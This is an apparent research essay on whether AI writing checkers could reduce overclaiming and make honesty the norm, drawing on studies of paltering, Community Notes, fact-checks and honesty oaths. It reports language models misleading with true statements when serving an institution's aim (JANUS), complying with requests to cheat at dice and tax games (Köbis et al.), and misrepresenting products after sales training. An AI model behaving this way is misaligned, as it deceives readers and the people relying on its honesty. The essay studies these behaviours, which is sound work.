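A developer could tell the tool to look for empty hedges like the one in the first revision. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) instructs an AI judge to count qualifiers such as "might" and "could" as possible weasel words. But a tool that flagged all such words would discourage honest caution, and writers would be encouraged to add empty hedges if it rewarded them. A more useful tool would prompt the author to say which result is uncertain and why.

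The second revision would be a palter if the researchers knew it would mislead. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) distinguish paltering, actively using true statements to mislead, from lying by omission, passively leaving out relevant information. If a journalist asked whether the trial had succeeded, answering "patients had significantly less pain at night" would be a palter, while not mentioning the main outcome to someone who had not asked would be an omission.

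Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, seems to be common, partly because people do not feel that they are lying. The Los Angeles Times (2016) reports that 52% of experienced negotiators on a Harvard executive course admitted to it. Participants in the research also considered it more ethical than an outright lie or a passive omission. In the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), Rogers says that palterers may "feel like they're not being as deceptive as liars". A tool that flags only false statements could therefore steer writers toward a form of deception that troubles them less, although these studies did not test that.

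The findings on paltering warrant some caution because one co-author, Francesca Gino, has faced allegations of data falsification in other studies. Gino denies the allegations. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* is a page for recording where the paltering paper's data came from.

Language models also mislead with true statements when given a goal to serve. For *JANUS* (2026), Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou wrote 160 scenarios in which an institution informs someone about a decision, such as whether to enrol at a university. Each scenario included three favourable and three unfavourable facts. They asked 12 versions of language models for a neutral summary and for one that served the institution's aim.

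When the models had an aim to serve, they tended to put the favourable facts earlier and describe them in more flattering terms, but they rarely left out more of the unfavourable facts than they did without one. They might also play down a cost, as in "just $8,900". Many of these summaries would have passed a check for false statements or missing facts. The researchers measured the wording, not what readers concluded, so they can't say how misleading the summaries were in practice.

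Language models can miss deception in other people's writing. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a Mistral model often labelled deceptive texts as truthful because they were consistent or factually sound. Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that AI reviewers of scientific papers can be easy to fool too.

Omissions are hard to detect even when nobody is trying to hide them. Litvak's AI reviewers together found 93 of the 100 planted errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Litvak had deleted the details of advance registration from one paper, along with a statement that the authors had reported every measure, and none of the systems flagged this. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the authors tested many outcomes and reported only the favourable ones.

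A tool could avoid this problem by asking every author, "Does the abstract give the result for the main outcome you chose in advance?" It would not have to detect that anything was missing. The Drug X researchers could still falsely answer "yes", but they might find lying harder than leaving a sentence out.

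## Do corrected writers become more accurate afterwards?

A flag can improve one sentence without changing how its author writes. Suppose the Drug X researchers accept a flag on their abstract and add the result on the main outcome. They have learned something if they include the main outcome in their next abstract without a reminder, but not if they overclaim again and wait for the tool to catch it. Most of the evidence on this question comes from social media users and politicians who were corrected publicly, after their claims had already spread.

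### What people post after a Community Note

Two studies measure the effects of public corrections, but neither shows whether the people corrected became more accurate in their other claims. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a community note on X cut a post's new views over the next 48 hours by 13.5% and its new likes by 44.1%. Total views fell by only 5.5%, because more than half of them came before the note. *Can Fact-checking Prevent Politicians from Lying?* (Lim, 2018) finds that presidential candidates were 9.5 percentage points less likely to repeat a statement after a fact-checker rated it false.

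In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note and collected 11.9 million posts. The notes date from October 2022 to June 2024.

X displays a proposed note only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful, so most proposed notes never appear. The researchers used posts whose proposed notes stayed hidden as a comparison group, matching 28,886 of them with 29,049 similar posts that had a displayed note. They matched the posts on the author's followers, verified status and account age, the post's topic and sentiment, and the date. If a note appeared 15 hours after a post, they also began the observation period for the matching post 15 hours after its publication.

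They then compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. If corrected authors and comparison authors both go from 50 posts a week to 45, the estimated effect of the note is zero. The comparison matters because a note can only follow a post, so the days before it often include a burst of activity. Without a comparison group, a return to normal could look like a response to the note.

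The main results cover each account's first note:

| Accounts | Outcome | Period after the note | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Posts | Four weeks | −0.1% | −2.7% to +2.6% |
| All | Misleading posts | Four days | +3.8% | −0.7% to +8.4% |
| Most misleading quarter | Posts | Four weeks | +10.2% | +3.6% to +17.2% |
| Most misleading quarter | Misleading posts | Four weeks | +8.3% | +0.9% to +16.2% |

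On average, authors did not post less or publish fewer misleading posts. Accounts in the "most misleading quarter", those whose other posts had looked the most misleading in the four days before the note, became more active. The difference between them and the remaining accounts was still significant after the researchers corrected for 14 comparisons.

The 8.3% rise in their misleading posts is less certain. Its p-value was 0.028, but it was one of six related comparisons, and correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.084 or 0.14, depending on the method. The paper's abstract therefore describes the evidence as "suggestive". Its significance statement leaves out that hedge and states that such accounts "subsequently produce more of it", a kind of strengthening that a checker should flag. The share of their posts that were misleading did not rise, so these accounts may have posted more of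 everything.

Chuai and colleagues suggest that some authors post more after a correction because they take the note as a threat to their reputation or identity and respond defensively. The attention a note brings is another possible reason. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the system, cites a finding that people often gain followers after a note, especially if they had few before. However, Chuai and colleagues cite newer research that found no meaningful change in follower numbers.

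The clearest increase was in misleading posts that were neither political nor highly toxic. These rose by 11.9%, and the result remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Political posts attract much attention from the volunteers who write notes, so some corrected writers may have moved to subjects where notes were less likely. The researchers could not tell whether this happened or whether these writers were posting more of their usual material.

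The same review cites studies in which people posted less after receiving a note, and in which their later posts showed "greater cognitive processing", but neither outcome measures accuracy.

### Can a language model count misleading posts?

The results for misleading posts depend on labels from GPT-5.4 mini, a small language model. It scored each post from 0 to 1 without searching the web, and the researchers counted scores above 0.86 as misleading. They tested it on 2,159 claims that the US fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. The model labelled 92% of the false and mostly false claims as misleading, but also 48% of the true and mostly true ones.

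Errors like these can hide an improvement. Suppose an author publishes 100 posts, of which 20 are misleading. At the error rates in the PolitiFact test, the model would label about 57 misleading, 38 of them wrongly. If a note then led the author to drop 5 of the 20 misleading posts, a fall of 25%, the model's count would fall by only about 8%. By the same arithmetic, the lower end of the interval for all accounts, −0.7%, would correspond to a real fall of about 2%. The labels could therefore hide a small improvement, but probably not a large one, at least in the first four days.

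The errors could also exaggerate the increase among the most misleading accounts. If those users posted more overall, the model would have wrongly labelled some of their additional sound posts as misleading. Ordinary posts may be easier to judge than the disputed claims PolitiFact selects. If so, both problems would be smaller than the test suggests.

The study has other limits. It was a quasi-experiment, so the corrected authors may have differed from the others in ways the matching missed. It left out accounts that had been suspended, deleted or made private before the researchers collected the data. They also could not tell whether authors had read the notes or agreed with them.

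### Public replies on Twitter

An experiment on Twitter (now X) found that correcting people could make what they shared afterwards slightly worse. In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) identified 2,000 users who had shared one of 11 false political stories. The researchers replied to them from automated accounts that looked human, were at least three months old and had at least 1,000 followers. The replies politely expressed doubt about the story and linked to an article on the fact-checking site Snopes.

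According to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, the quality of the news sources that corrected users retweeted fell by about 1% over the next 24 hours. Their retweets also became slightly more partisan and used language that was about 3% more toxic. These effects were a little larger when the correction came from an account that appeared to support the same party as the user, so hostility between parties does not seem to explain them.

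Correction did not measurably improve or worsen the tweets that people wrote themselves, which is consistent with the average result for Community Notes. David Rand, one of the researchers, thinks these tweets did not get worse because people spend more time on them than on deciding what to retweet. In his view, a public correction shifts attention from accuracy to social concerns such as embarrassment. The decline in retweet quality therefore has limited relevance to a writing tool, and the result for people's own tweets is more relevant.

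### Politicians who expect to be checked

Politicians have more to lose from being caught making false claims. Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, tested whether reminding them of this would make them more careful. Before the November 2012 election, they randomly divided 1,169 state legislators in nine US states into three groups. One group received three letters warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputation and their chances of re-election, with examples of politicians PolitiFact had rated "pants on fire", its worst rating. A second group received letters that mentioned only a study of politicians' accuracy, and the third received no letters.

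The researchers then counted legislators who received a poor rating from PolitiFact or had their accuracy questioned in the media. They found 5 among those warned about fact-checkers (1.3%) and 22 in the other two groups combined (2.8%). The letters did not seem to reduce how much legislators said in public.

This evidence is encouraging but fragile. The main p-value was 0.028, from a one-sided test, which can detect only a reduction. A two-sided test would double it to 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. PolitiFact rated only 26 of the legislators during the study, so most misleading statements probably went unnoticed. Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that legislators might have avoided criticism by making fewer specific claims. After the election, the letters had no significant effect on PolitiFact ratings.

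*Fact-Checking Politicians* (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2026) describes a newer experiment in Italy that measured the statements themselves. The researchers worked with the fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica and followed 55 members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, they randomly chose one politician who had made an incorrect statement the week before. Pagella Politica published a fact-check of one of that politician's incorrect statements and tagged the politician on Twitter.

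Before the fact-checks, the ten chosen politicians made an average of 0.67 incorrect statements a week. A fact-check reduced this by an estimated 0.38, and the effect lasted for up to eight weeks. Part of that drop would have happened anyway, because people picked just after a mistake tend to make fewer the following week. Comparing the chosen politicians only with others who had been eligible that week lowered the estimate to 0.27. Ten politicians is a small group, but a pilot study and a separate observational study also suggested that fact-checks reduce incorrect statements.

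The politicians made fewer statements overall but no more correct ones, and a larger share of what they said was too vague to check. A writing tool could have the same effect. The Drug X researchers might learn to write that the drug "offers new hope for people in pain", which states no result to check against the data.

Mattozzi and colleagues doubt that the politicians were simply learning from honest mistakes, because those whom Pagella Politica had already caught in the previous year responded at least as strongly as the others. They think it more likely that each additional fact-check does more damage to a politician's career or self-image than the last. If so, the improvement depends on public exposure, which a private flag doesn't provide.

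### Private warnings before posting

A private flag will probably work better than a public correction, because the writer doesn't have to save face in front of others. It also arrives before the writer has publicly committed to the claim and has a position to defend. Rand contrasts the Twitter experiment with his earlier research, in which neutral reminders about accuracy improved the quality of the news people shared.

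But a writer can ignore a private flag without consequence. In *AI assistance in peer feedback provision*, students received AI comments on the feedback they had written for classmates, and only 9% of the suggestions led to revisions. This figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because most of the comments were positive and may have called for no change. Still, writers who see no reason to revise a draft have little reason to write the next one differently.

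The closest study that warned writers privately and then followed up concerns offensive language. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, studied 219,052 Twitter users over six weeks. When people in the test group tried to send a reply that software had rated as offensive, they saw a prompt that let them edit it, delete it or send it anyway. They sent 69% of these replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Overall, the test group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, with no significant change in total replies.

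Everyone in the study had written at least one reply that qualified for a prompt. After that first reply, people in the test group wrote about 11% fewer qualifying replies than people in the control group, by the researchers' counts. This suggests that the prompts influenced what people wrote later, as well as the replies they were about to send.

However, the prompts stayed on for the whole six weeks. People may have held back because they expected another prompt, or because revising the first reply had calmed the argument. People who saw several prompts also became more likely to send their replies unchanged.

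A checker for misleading claims would face two further difficulties. Most flags from the overclaim checkers tested so far have been wrong, whereas human reviewers agreed that 95% of a sample of replies that qualified for a prompt were toxic. Researchers who overclaim may also sincerely believe their claims, unlike someone who writes an insult in anger and may regret it a minute later.

We can learn even less about later accuracy from other trials of private warnings. The Wikimedia Foundation planned to measure how many new editors returned after seeing Tone Check, and the 28-day trial of Reddit's Post Guidance measured whether posts broke a community's rules.

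### When the tool is taken away

The best way to find out whether writers have learned from a tool is to test them without it. Researchers did this with students who had been using AI prompts to improve their feedback on classmates' work. Some students then kept the prompts, some lost them, some got a checklist for monitoring their own work instead, and some had both the prompts and the checklist.

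Students' feedback improved with AI prompts but got worse when the prompts were removed, according to PsyPost's *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it*. The study, *Impact of AI assistance on student agency*, concludes that students tended to rely on the AI instead of learning from it. Checklists made up for some of the loss but were less effective than the prompts, and giving students both was no better than giving them the prompts alone.

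How much writers learn from a flag may depend on the kind of help it gives. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes research in which students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked practised less and learned less. The researchers suggest that alerts can avoid this if they point out an important decision without giving the answer. For the Drug X abstract, such an alert might read "Check this conclusion against your main outcome", leaving the writers to find the conflict and rewrite the sentence. A tool that supplied the corrected sentence would save them time but might teach them less.

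*Teacher, peer, or AI?* (Weidlich et al., 2025) compared comments on students' work from teachers, classmates and a language model. Students found the teachers' comments less fair and harder to accept, and were less willing to revise in response. Yet the teachers' comments produced the largest improvement in scientific argumentation, and the language model's produced the smallest improvement overall. A developer who judged a writing tool by how readily writers accepted its flags could therefore choose a version that taught them less.

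No published study appears to have tested whether private flags make people more honest, or even more accurate, once the flags stop. Such a study would have to randomly give some researchers a checker for one manuscript, take it away for the next, and ask experts who did not know which researchers had used it to look for overclaims in the second draft. It would need nearly 400 researchers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of drafts with an overclaim. The BMJ Open trial of requests to remove spin had 54 manuscripts in each group.

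## Could such tools make honesty the norm?

A checker might raise a group's standards even if it taught individual users nothing. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's theory of norms explains what this would take. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild*, she treats norms as rules that people prefer to follow only if they have certain expectations of others. An empirical expectation is a belief about what other people do. A normative expectation is a belief about what other people think one should do, often backed by the threat of blame.

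Under such a norm, the Drug X researchers would put their main outcome in the abstract because they expected rival teams to do the same and expected criticism if they left it out. If they think their rivals exaggerate, they will expect an accurate abstract to look weak beside the others. Every researcher would benefit from a literature they could trust, but each can gain a little more by exaggerating while the others are accurate.

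The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes one view in which norms are clusters of self-fulfilling expectations. On this view, a group can get stuck at a low standard as easily as a high one. Suppose a field has 100 researchers. Twenty always write accurate abstracts, and the other 80 do so only if they believe that at least half of their colleagues do. While they see only 20 colleagues doing so, the 80 have no reason to change. If a checker leads 35 of them to fix their abstracts, and everyone notices that 55 abstracts are now accurate, the remaining 45 will follow. The new standard could then survive without the checker.

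If nobody notices, the 45 stay as they are. Private flags have this problem because they can improve a text without changing what anyone believes about other writers. A conference could make the change visible by publishing the share of abstracts that report the main result, without naming authors. Blame matters too. If researchers run a checker only because their colleagues do, they are following what Bicchieri calls a descriptive norm, and nobody will criticise those who stop.

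### Forethought's case that honesty could pay

Forethought applies similar reasoning to society as a whole and compares dishonesty to corruption. In a high-honesty equilibrium, most public statements are honest, people disapprove of the exceptions, and it is often worth someone's time to investigate a suspicious claim. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lying is so common that liars face few consequences. Forethought argues that AI could push society toward the high-honesty equilibrium by greatly reducing the effort needed to check claims, and that such shifts are easier while a new technology is changing how people communicate.

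Whether such tools make honesty the norm depends on both the chance of getting caught and the penalty. Suppose a researcher gains 10 points of career benefit by exaggerating a result and loses 50 if caught. With a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected loss is 2.5 points, so the researcher gains on average by exaggerating. If easier checking raises the chance to 30%, the expected loss is 15 points and honesty is the better choice. But in a field where colleagues tolerate exaggeration, a researcher who is caught might lose only 8 points. Exaggerating would then bring a net gain even if every case were caught. Exposure without blame may be roughly what happens on X, where public notes did not detectably reduce the number of misleading posts that people went on to write after being corrected.

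In this argument, tools for readers provide most of the deterrent. For example, Forethought proposes a reliability tracker that would score public figures on whether their factual claims, predictions and promises held up. A tool that checks writers' own drafts would let them find problems before readers did, so they would have more reason to use it if they expected readers to check.

Forethought itself doubts that adoption will be easy. The tools are most valuable if they reach many people, but most people will not care enough to look for them. One solution is to build the checks into platforms and browsers that people already use. Another is to serve experts, whose work can then benefit others, as weather satellites improve forecasts for people who never look at satellite data. Forethought also expects unreliable sources to attack any tool that rates them, and perhaps to create rival tools.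 It warns that AI could make public honesty much worse as well as better.

Commenters on *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Forethought, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2026) also worried mainly about adoption. One wrote that browser extensions are almost never widely adopted, but then noted that about 30% of internet users have an ad blocker. Another suggested adding the checks to AI assistants. That seems more promising for writers, since many already ask assistants for help with drafts. A check that ran by default would also reach people who would never install a plugin.

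### When "I didn't know" becomes a weaker excuse

Checkers could also make blame more likely by weakening the common defence that the writer did not notice the problem. Suppose a field's papers contain 100 misleading claims, of which 70 are slips and 30 are deliberate. If checkers remove 60% of the slips and none of the deliberate claims, 28 slips and 30 deliberate claims remain, so the deliberate share rises from 30% to 52%. Readers would see fewer misleading claims but have more reason to suspect that each one was deliberate.

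All these numbers are invented, and the table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Slips left | Deliberate claims left | Deliberate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Checker removes 60% of slips | 28 | 30 | 52% |
| Checker removes 27% of slips | 51 | 30 | 37% |
| Checker removes 60% of slips and 30% of deliberate claims | 28 | 21 | 43% |
| Checker removes 60% of both | 28 | 12 | 30% |
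| Only 10 claims are deliberate at the start; checker removes 60% of slips | 36 | 10 | 22% |

Deliberate claims make up a larger share of the remaining misleading claims only if checkers remove a larger proportion of slips than of deliberate claims. That is plausible, since someone who means to mislead has less reason to accept a flag. But some of these writers may revise their claims once they see how easily others could spot the problem. The excuse of an honest mistake would then lose less credibility, but readers would be better off with fewer misleading claims.

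The 60% figure is optimistic. Only about 27% of the ICLR reviewers who received AI comments revised their reviews, and at that rate the deliberate share would reach 37%. The starting split between deliberate claims and slips is even less certain. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, believe that most exaggerations in press releases are unintentional and come from a desire to be clear and make an impact, though they did not measure intent. If they are right and only 10 of the 100 claims are deliberate, most of the claims that remain after everyone adopts a checker will still be slips.

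Even in the original example, 28 of the 58 remaining claims are honest mistakes, so readers who treated every one as a lie would be wrong almost half the time. The calculation also leaves out writers who half suspect a claim is too strong and prefer not to check.

If a checker were usually wrong, as ScientistCrew's auditor was on finished papers, writers would also have a new excuse. They could reasonably say that a correct flag they dismissed had looked like another false one. "I didn't know" becomes a weak excuse only when flags are accurate enough for a careful writer to take seriously.

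A norm of running the check may be easier to establish than a norm of never overclaiming, because colleagues can see whether someone has run the check. For example, the two psychology journals that adopted statcheck made it a routine part of peer review, apparently with good results.

### Letting the AI do the exaggerating

AI can also give writers something else to blame. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how honestly people behave when a machine acts for them. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned the reported number in cents for each roll. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

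| Who reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program following the participant's exact rules | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples the participant chose | About 50% |
| A program with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people were given the same tasks but could decline to delegate, and the results for those who delegated were very similar. The examples and the dial let people profit from false reports without spelling out a lie. Asking an assistant to make an abstract "more compelling" may work the same way, so the Drug X researchers could end up with "highly effective" in theirs without having typed it.

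However, written instructions had a smaller effect. When people told a language model or another person how to report the rolls, about a quarter said they had asked for cheating, roughly the same share as with exact rules. They did not clearly ask for more cheating from the model than from the person. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, people asked the model to cheat slightly more. They intended it to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for a human agent.

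People and models differed much more in whether they obeyed. Köbis and colleagues report that human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. But a co-author or press officer can object to an exaggeration, and a writer who turns to a compliant assistant instead loses that check.

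Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easier for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. A writing assistant could follow this advice by listing every claim it has strengthened and asking the author to approve each one, so that the author could not later say they hadn't noticed the changes.

### Does accuracy cost attention?

Exaggeration has rewards, though the measured rewards are often modest. Spin made cancer researchers rate treatments slightly higher, and El and Zou's models misrepresented products slightly more often after training to win customers. If every grant applicant calls their project "unprecedented", the word helps nobody stand out, but an applicant who drops it may look less ambitious.

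Press officers have particular reason to worry that accurate wording would reduce coverage, because their job is to get research into the news. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested whether it would. Nine UK press offices sent in 312 press releases about health research before publication. The researchers randomly chose which releases would receive suggestions for matching the headline and main claims to the evidence. For observational studies, this meant replacing "drinking wine increases cancer risk" with wording such as "may increase". Other releases received a suggested statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, and some received both. The control releases received only an irrelevant synonym change.

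The press offices could refuse suggestions. For observational studies, they accepted 41% of the changes to headlines, 60% of the changes to main claims and 59% of the caveats. The process was fairly close to what an author-side tool would do, except that people wrote the suggestions.

News outlets covered 55% of the press releases in the groups that were eligible for suggestions about claims and 55% of the others. This is weak evidence that cautious wording doesn't reduce coverage, because the confidence interval allows for a fall to about 46% or a rise to about 61%. The two sets of releases also ended up with similar wording, because many press officers had written cautiously without being asked. Among releases about observational studies, 91% of the main claims were cautious in the groups eligible for suggestions and 82% in the others. Even if cautious wording cut a release's chance of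 coverage by 20 percentage points, a 9-point difference in wording would lower the group's coverage by only about 2 points, which the trial could easily have missed.

Adams and colleagues therefore also compared releases by their final wording. Coverage was about the same, at 58% to 60%, whether or not the claims matched the evidence. It was higher for releases with a statement about cause and effect (66%) than for those without one (52%). These comparisons are no longer randomized, so the studies may have differed in other ways. They also count all coverage equally, regardless of how many people read it. The evidence gives press officers little reason to fear that caution will reduce coverage, but it does not show whether caution makes it harder for researchers to publish or win grants.

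The trial also gives some evidence that the norm may have been changing. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10% of the press offices' releases about observational studies included a caveat about cause and effect. In the trial, more than 30% of the drafts had one before the researchers suggested anything. The press officers may have been more careful because they knew that researchers were watching, or the offices that volunteered may already have been changing.

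In December 2014, a well-publicised study traced much of the exaggeration in health news to press releases. Bratton and colleagues then looked for a wider change in releases from 20 universities and the medical journal BMJ, leaving out those whose papers already overstated the evidence. The share of releases that presented a correlation as a cause fell from 28% in the months before the study appeared to 13% in the same months of the following year.

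Press officers had discussed the study at conferences and online, so they may have come to expect more care from one another and more criticism for exaggerating. But the comparison covers only 98 releases, and the rate in 2011 was 19%, so 2014 may just have been an unusually bad year. The much larger automated count by Yu's group found only a slight decline in exaggeration since 2010. Press officers also cannot fix the papers, and Bratton and colleagues estimate that 40% of the journal articles based on correlations already made causal claims.

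### Oaths, signatures and moral reminders

A checker could also appeal to writers' honesty directly, for instance by asking them to confirm that an abstract is accurate. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 honesty oaths in an experiment with 21,506 people in the UK and the US. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their own income. They paid 35% of this reported income in tax, which went to the Red Cross, so they could keep more by reporting less. Most first agreed to one of the oaths, while a control group saw none. The table gives some of the results from the 2024 preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*.

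| Oath | Average share of income reported | People who underreported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain promise to provide honest information | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Promise to report income from the sorting task honestly | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| Plain promise, plus a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Plain promise, plus a statement that most people think honest reporting is right | 87.0% | 24.3% |
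| Plain promise, plus a statement that 89% of earlier participants were honest | 86.7% | 23.4% |
| Plain promise, made "to earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% | 28.8% |

Ten of the 21 oaths had a statistically significant effect. The most successful ones named the specific behaviour or made the rules clearer, whereas appeals to trust, empathy or good character did little. Oaths worked slightly better when people took them just before reporting their income (87.4% of income reported) than before the sorting task (85.0%). The best oath was more effective when people had to retype it instead of ticking a box.

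Two of the oaths in the table match Bicchieri's two kinds of expectation. One included information about what others do, and the other about what others think is right. Both did better than having people take no oath, but none of the oaths was clearly better than the plain promise once Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The extra information about other people may have added nothing.

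Other studies also find small effects. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* combined seven experiments and found that an oath reduced dishonesty by 0.13 standard deviations. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an oath cut lies that benefited only the liar by 70% but had no significant effect on lies that benefited both players. The second kind may be more relevant to research, because an exaggerated abstract can help the authors, their university and the journal, while the people it misleads have no part in writing it.

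One well-known method of making people more honest has failed to replicate. In 2012, a widely cited paper reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), which the 2012 paper's researchers co-wrote, found no such effect in six studies with 5,794 people. It also reported that in the original field experiment with car insurance customers, one group's cars had about 15,000 more miles on the odometer than the other's before the experiment began, which should not happen if the groups are random. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021, according to a co-author's note on Many Co-Authors.

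The other shortcut was to remind people of morality. In a 2008 experiment, participants who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles on average than those who had recalled books from school, apparently because they cheated less. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues repeated the experiment in many laboratories (*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, 2018). In their main analysis of 4,674 people at 19 laboratories, those who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles, a difference that could be due to chance.

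A general reminder to be honest is therefore unlikely to help much in a writing tool. A specific question beside the abstract, such as whether it reports the main outcome, would probably help more. Köbis and colleagues found something similar with language models, which cheated least when a message at the end of the request specifically forbade misreporting die rolls. But people in these games knew exactly what they had earned or solved, while researchers deciding whether "effective" is a fair description can much more easily persuade themselves that it is. Developers should also test their wording, because the experts who helped design the oath study could not predict which oaths would work best.

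### Too much trust in unflagged text

When some claims carry warnings, readers may assume someone has checked the others and found them sound. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect and first studied it with warning labels on false news headlines. Readers don't see an author-side tool's flags, so the first person at risk is the writer, who may take a clean report as proof that the draft is accurate. Readers could make the same mistake if papers carried a badge saying AI had checked them.

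It is reasonable to put some extra trust in sentences that a checker has not flagged, but how much depends on the checker. Suppose a draft has 10 overclaims and 200 sound sentences, so about 5% of its sentences are overclaims. If a checker flags 8 of the overclaims and 10 of the sound sentences, only 2 of the 192 unflagged sentences are overclaims, or about 1%. If a weaker checker flags 2 of the overclaims and 10 of the sound sentences, 8 of the 198 unflagged sentences are overclaims, or about 4%, so the lack of a flag is little reason for extra trust. Writers and readers usually can't tell which kind of checker they are dealing with.

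The danger is greater when a tool checks only one kind of problem. Statcheck would find nothing wrong with the Drug X paper, and a "checked" badge could make its misleading conclusion more persuasive. A dishonest author could also say that the paper had passed, which is a better excuse than "I didn't know".

A tool can reduce this risk by stating exactly what it checked, for example "12 p-values recalculated; conclusions not compared with results". Some readers will ignore the second half, so it is safer to show such reports only to authors and editors, who can act on the gaps, than to put a badge on the published paper. But this makes it harder for readers to see that standards have risen, and they would need to see that for the norm to change.

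### Who decides what counts as misleading?

If most writers used the same checker, its developer would greatly influence what people felt able to write. That influence could be uneven without anyone intending it. A rule against causal wording would flag German authors more often than American ones, and a single guideline led Grok's notes on X to support one side of the abortion debate more often than the other. A developer could also be lenient toward claims about its own products.

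Forethought's main proposed safeguard is to let people inspect a rating tool's methods, and perhaps its individual judgements. For AI models, it also suggests "flip tests", in which testers change only the organisation or political side in a passage and see whether the model's answer changes. A checker that objected to "our model is the safest" from one company but not from another would fail the test.

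Publishing a writing checker's rules makes them easier to get around. Forethought suggests sometimes changing the methods of its proposed tests for AI models so that developers do not simply train for high scores. If a writing checker did the same, writers would find it harder to predict what would count as misleading.

Competition between checkers would limit any one developer's power, but it would let writers choose the most lenient one. A group also can't blame someone for breaking a standard unless its members roughly agree on what the standard is.

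Developers would have less power if their checkers only compared claims with the author's own results, because they would not have to decide who is right about abortion or gun control. Someone would still have to decide how strong a result justifies the word "effective", but researchers in each field could do that themselves. Wikipedia's Tone Check is somewhat similar, since volunteers had their own rules about promotional wording long before the software existed. A medical journal could ask its authors and reviewers to judge a few hundred sample sentences, publish the results, and have its checker flag only the kinds of claim that a large majority considered misleading.
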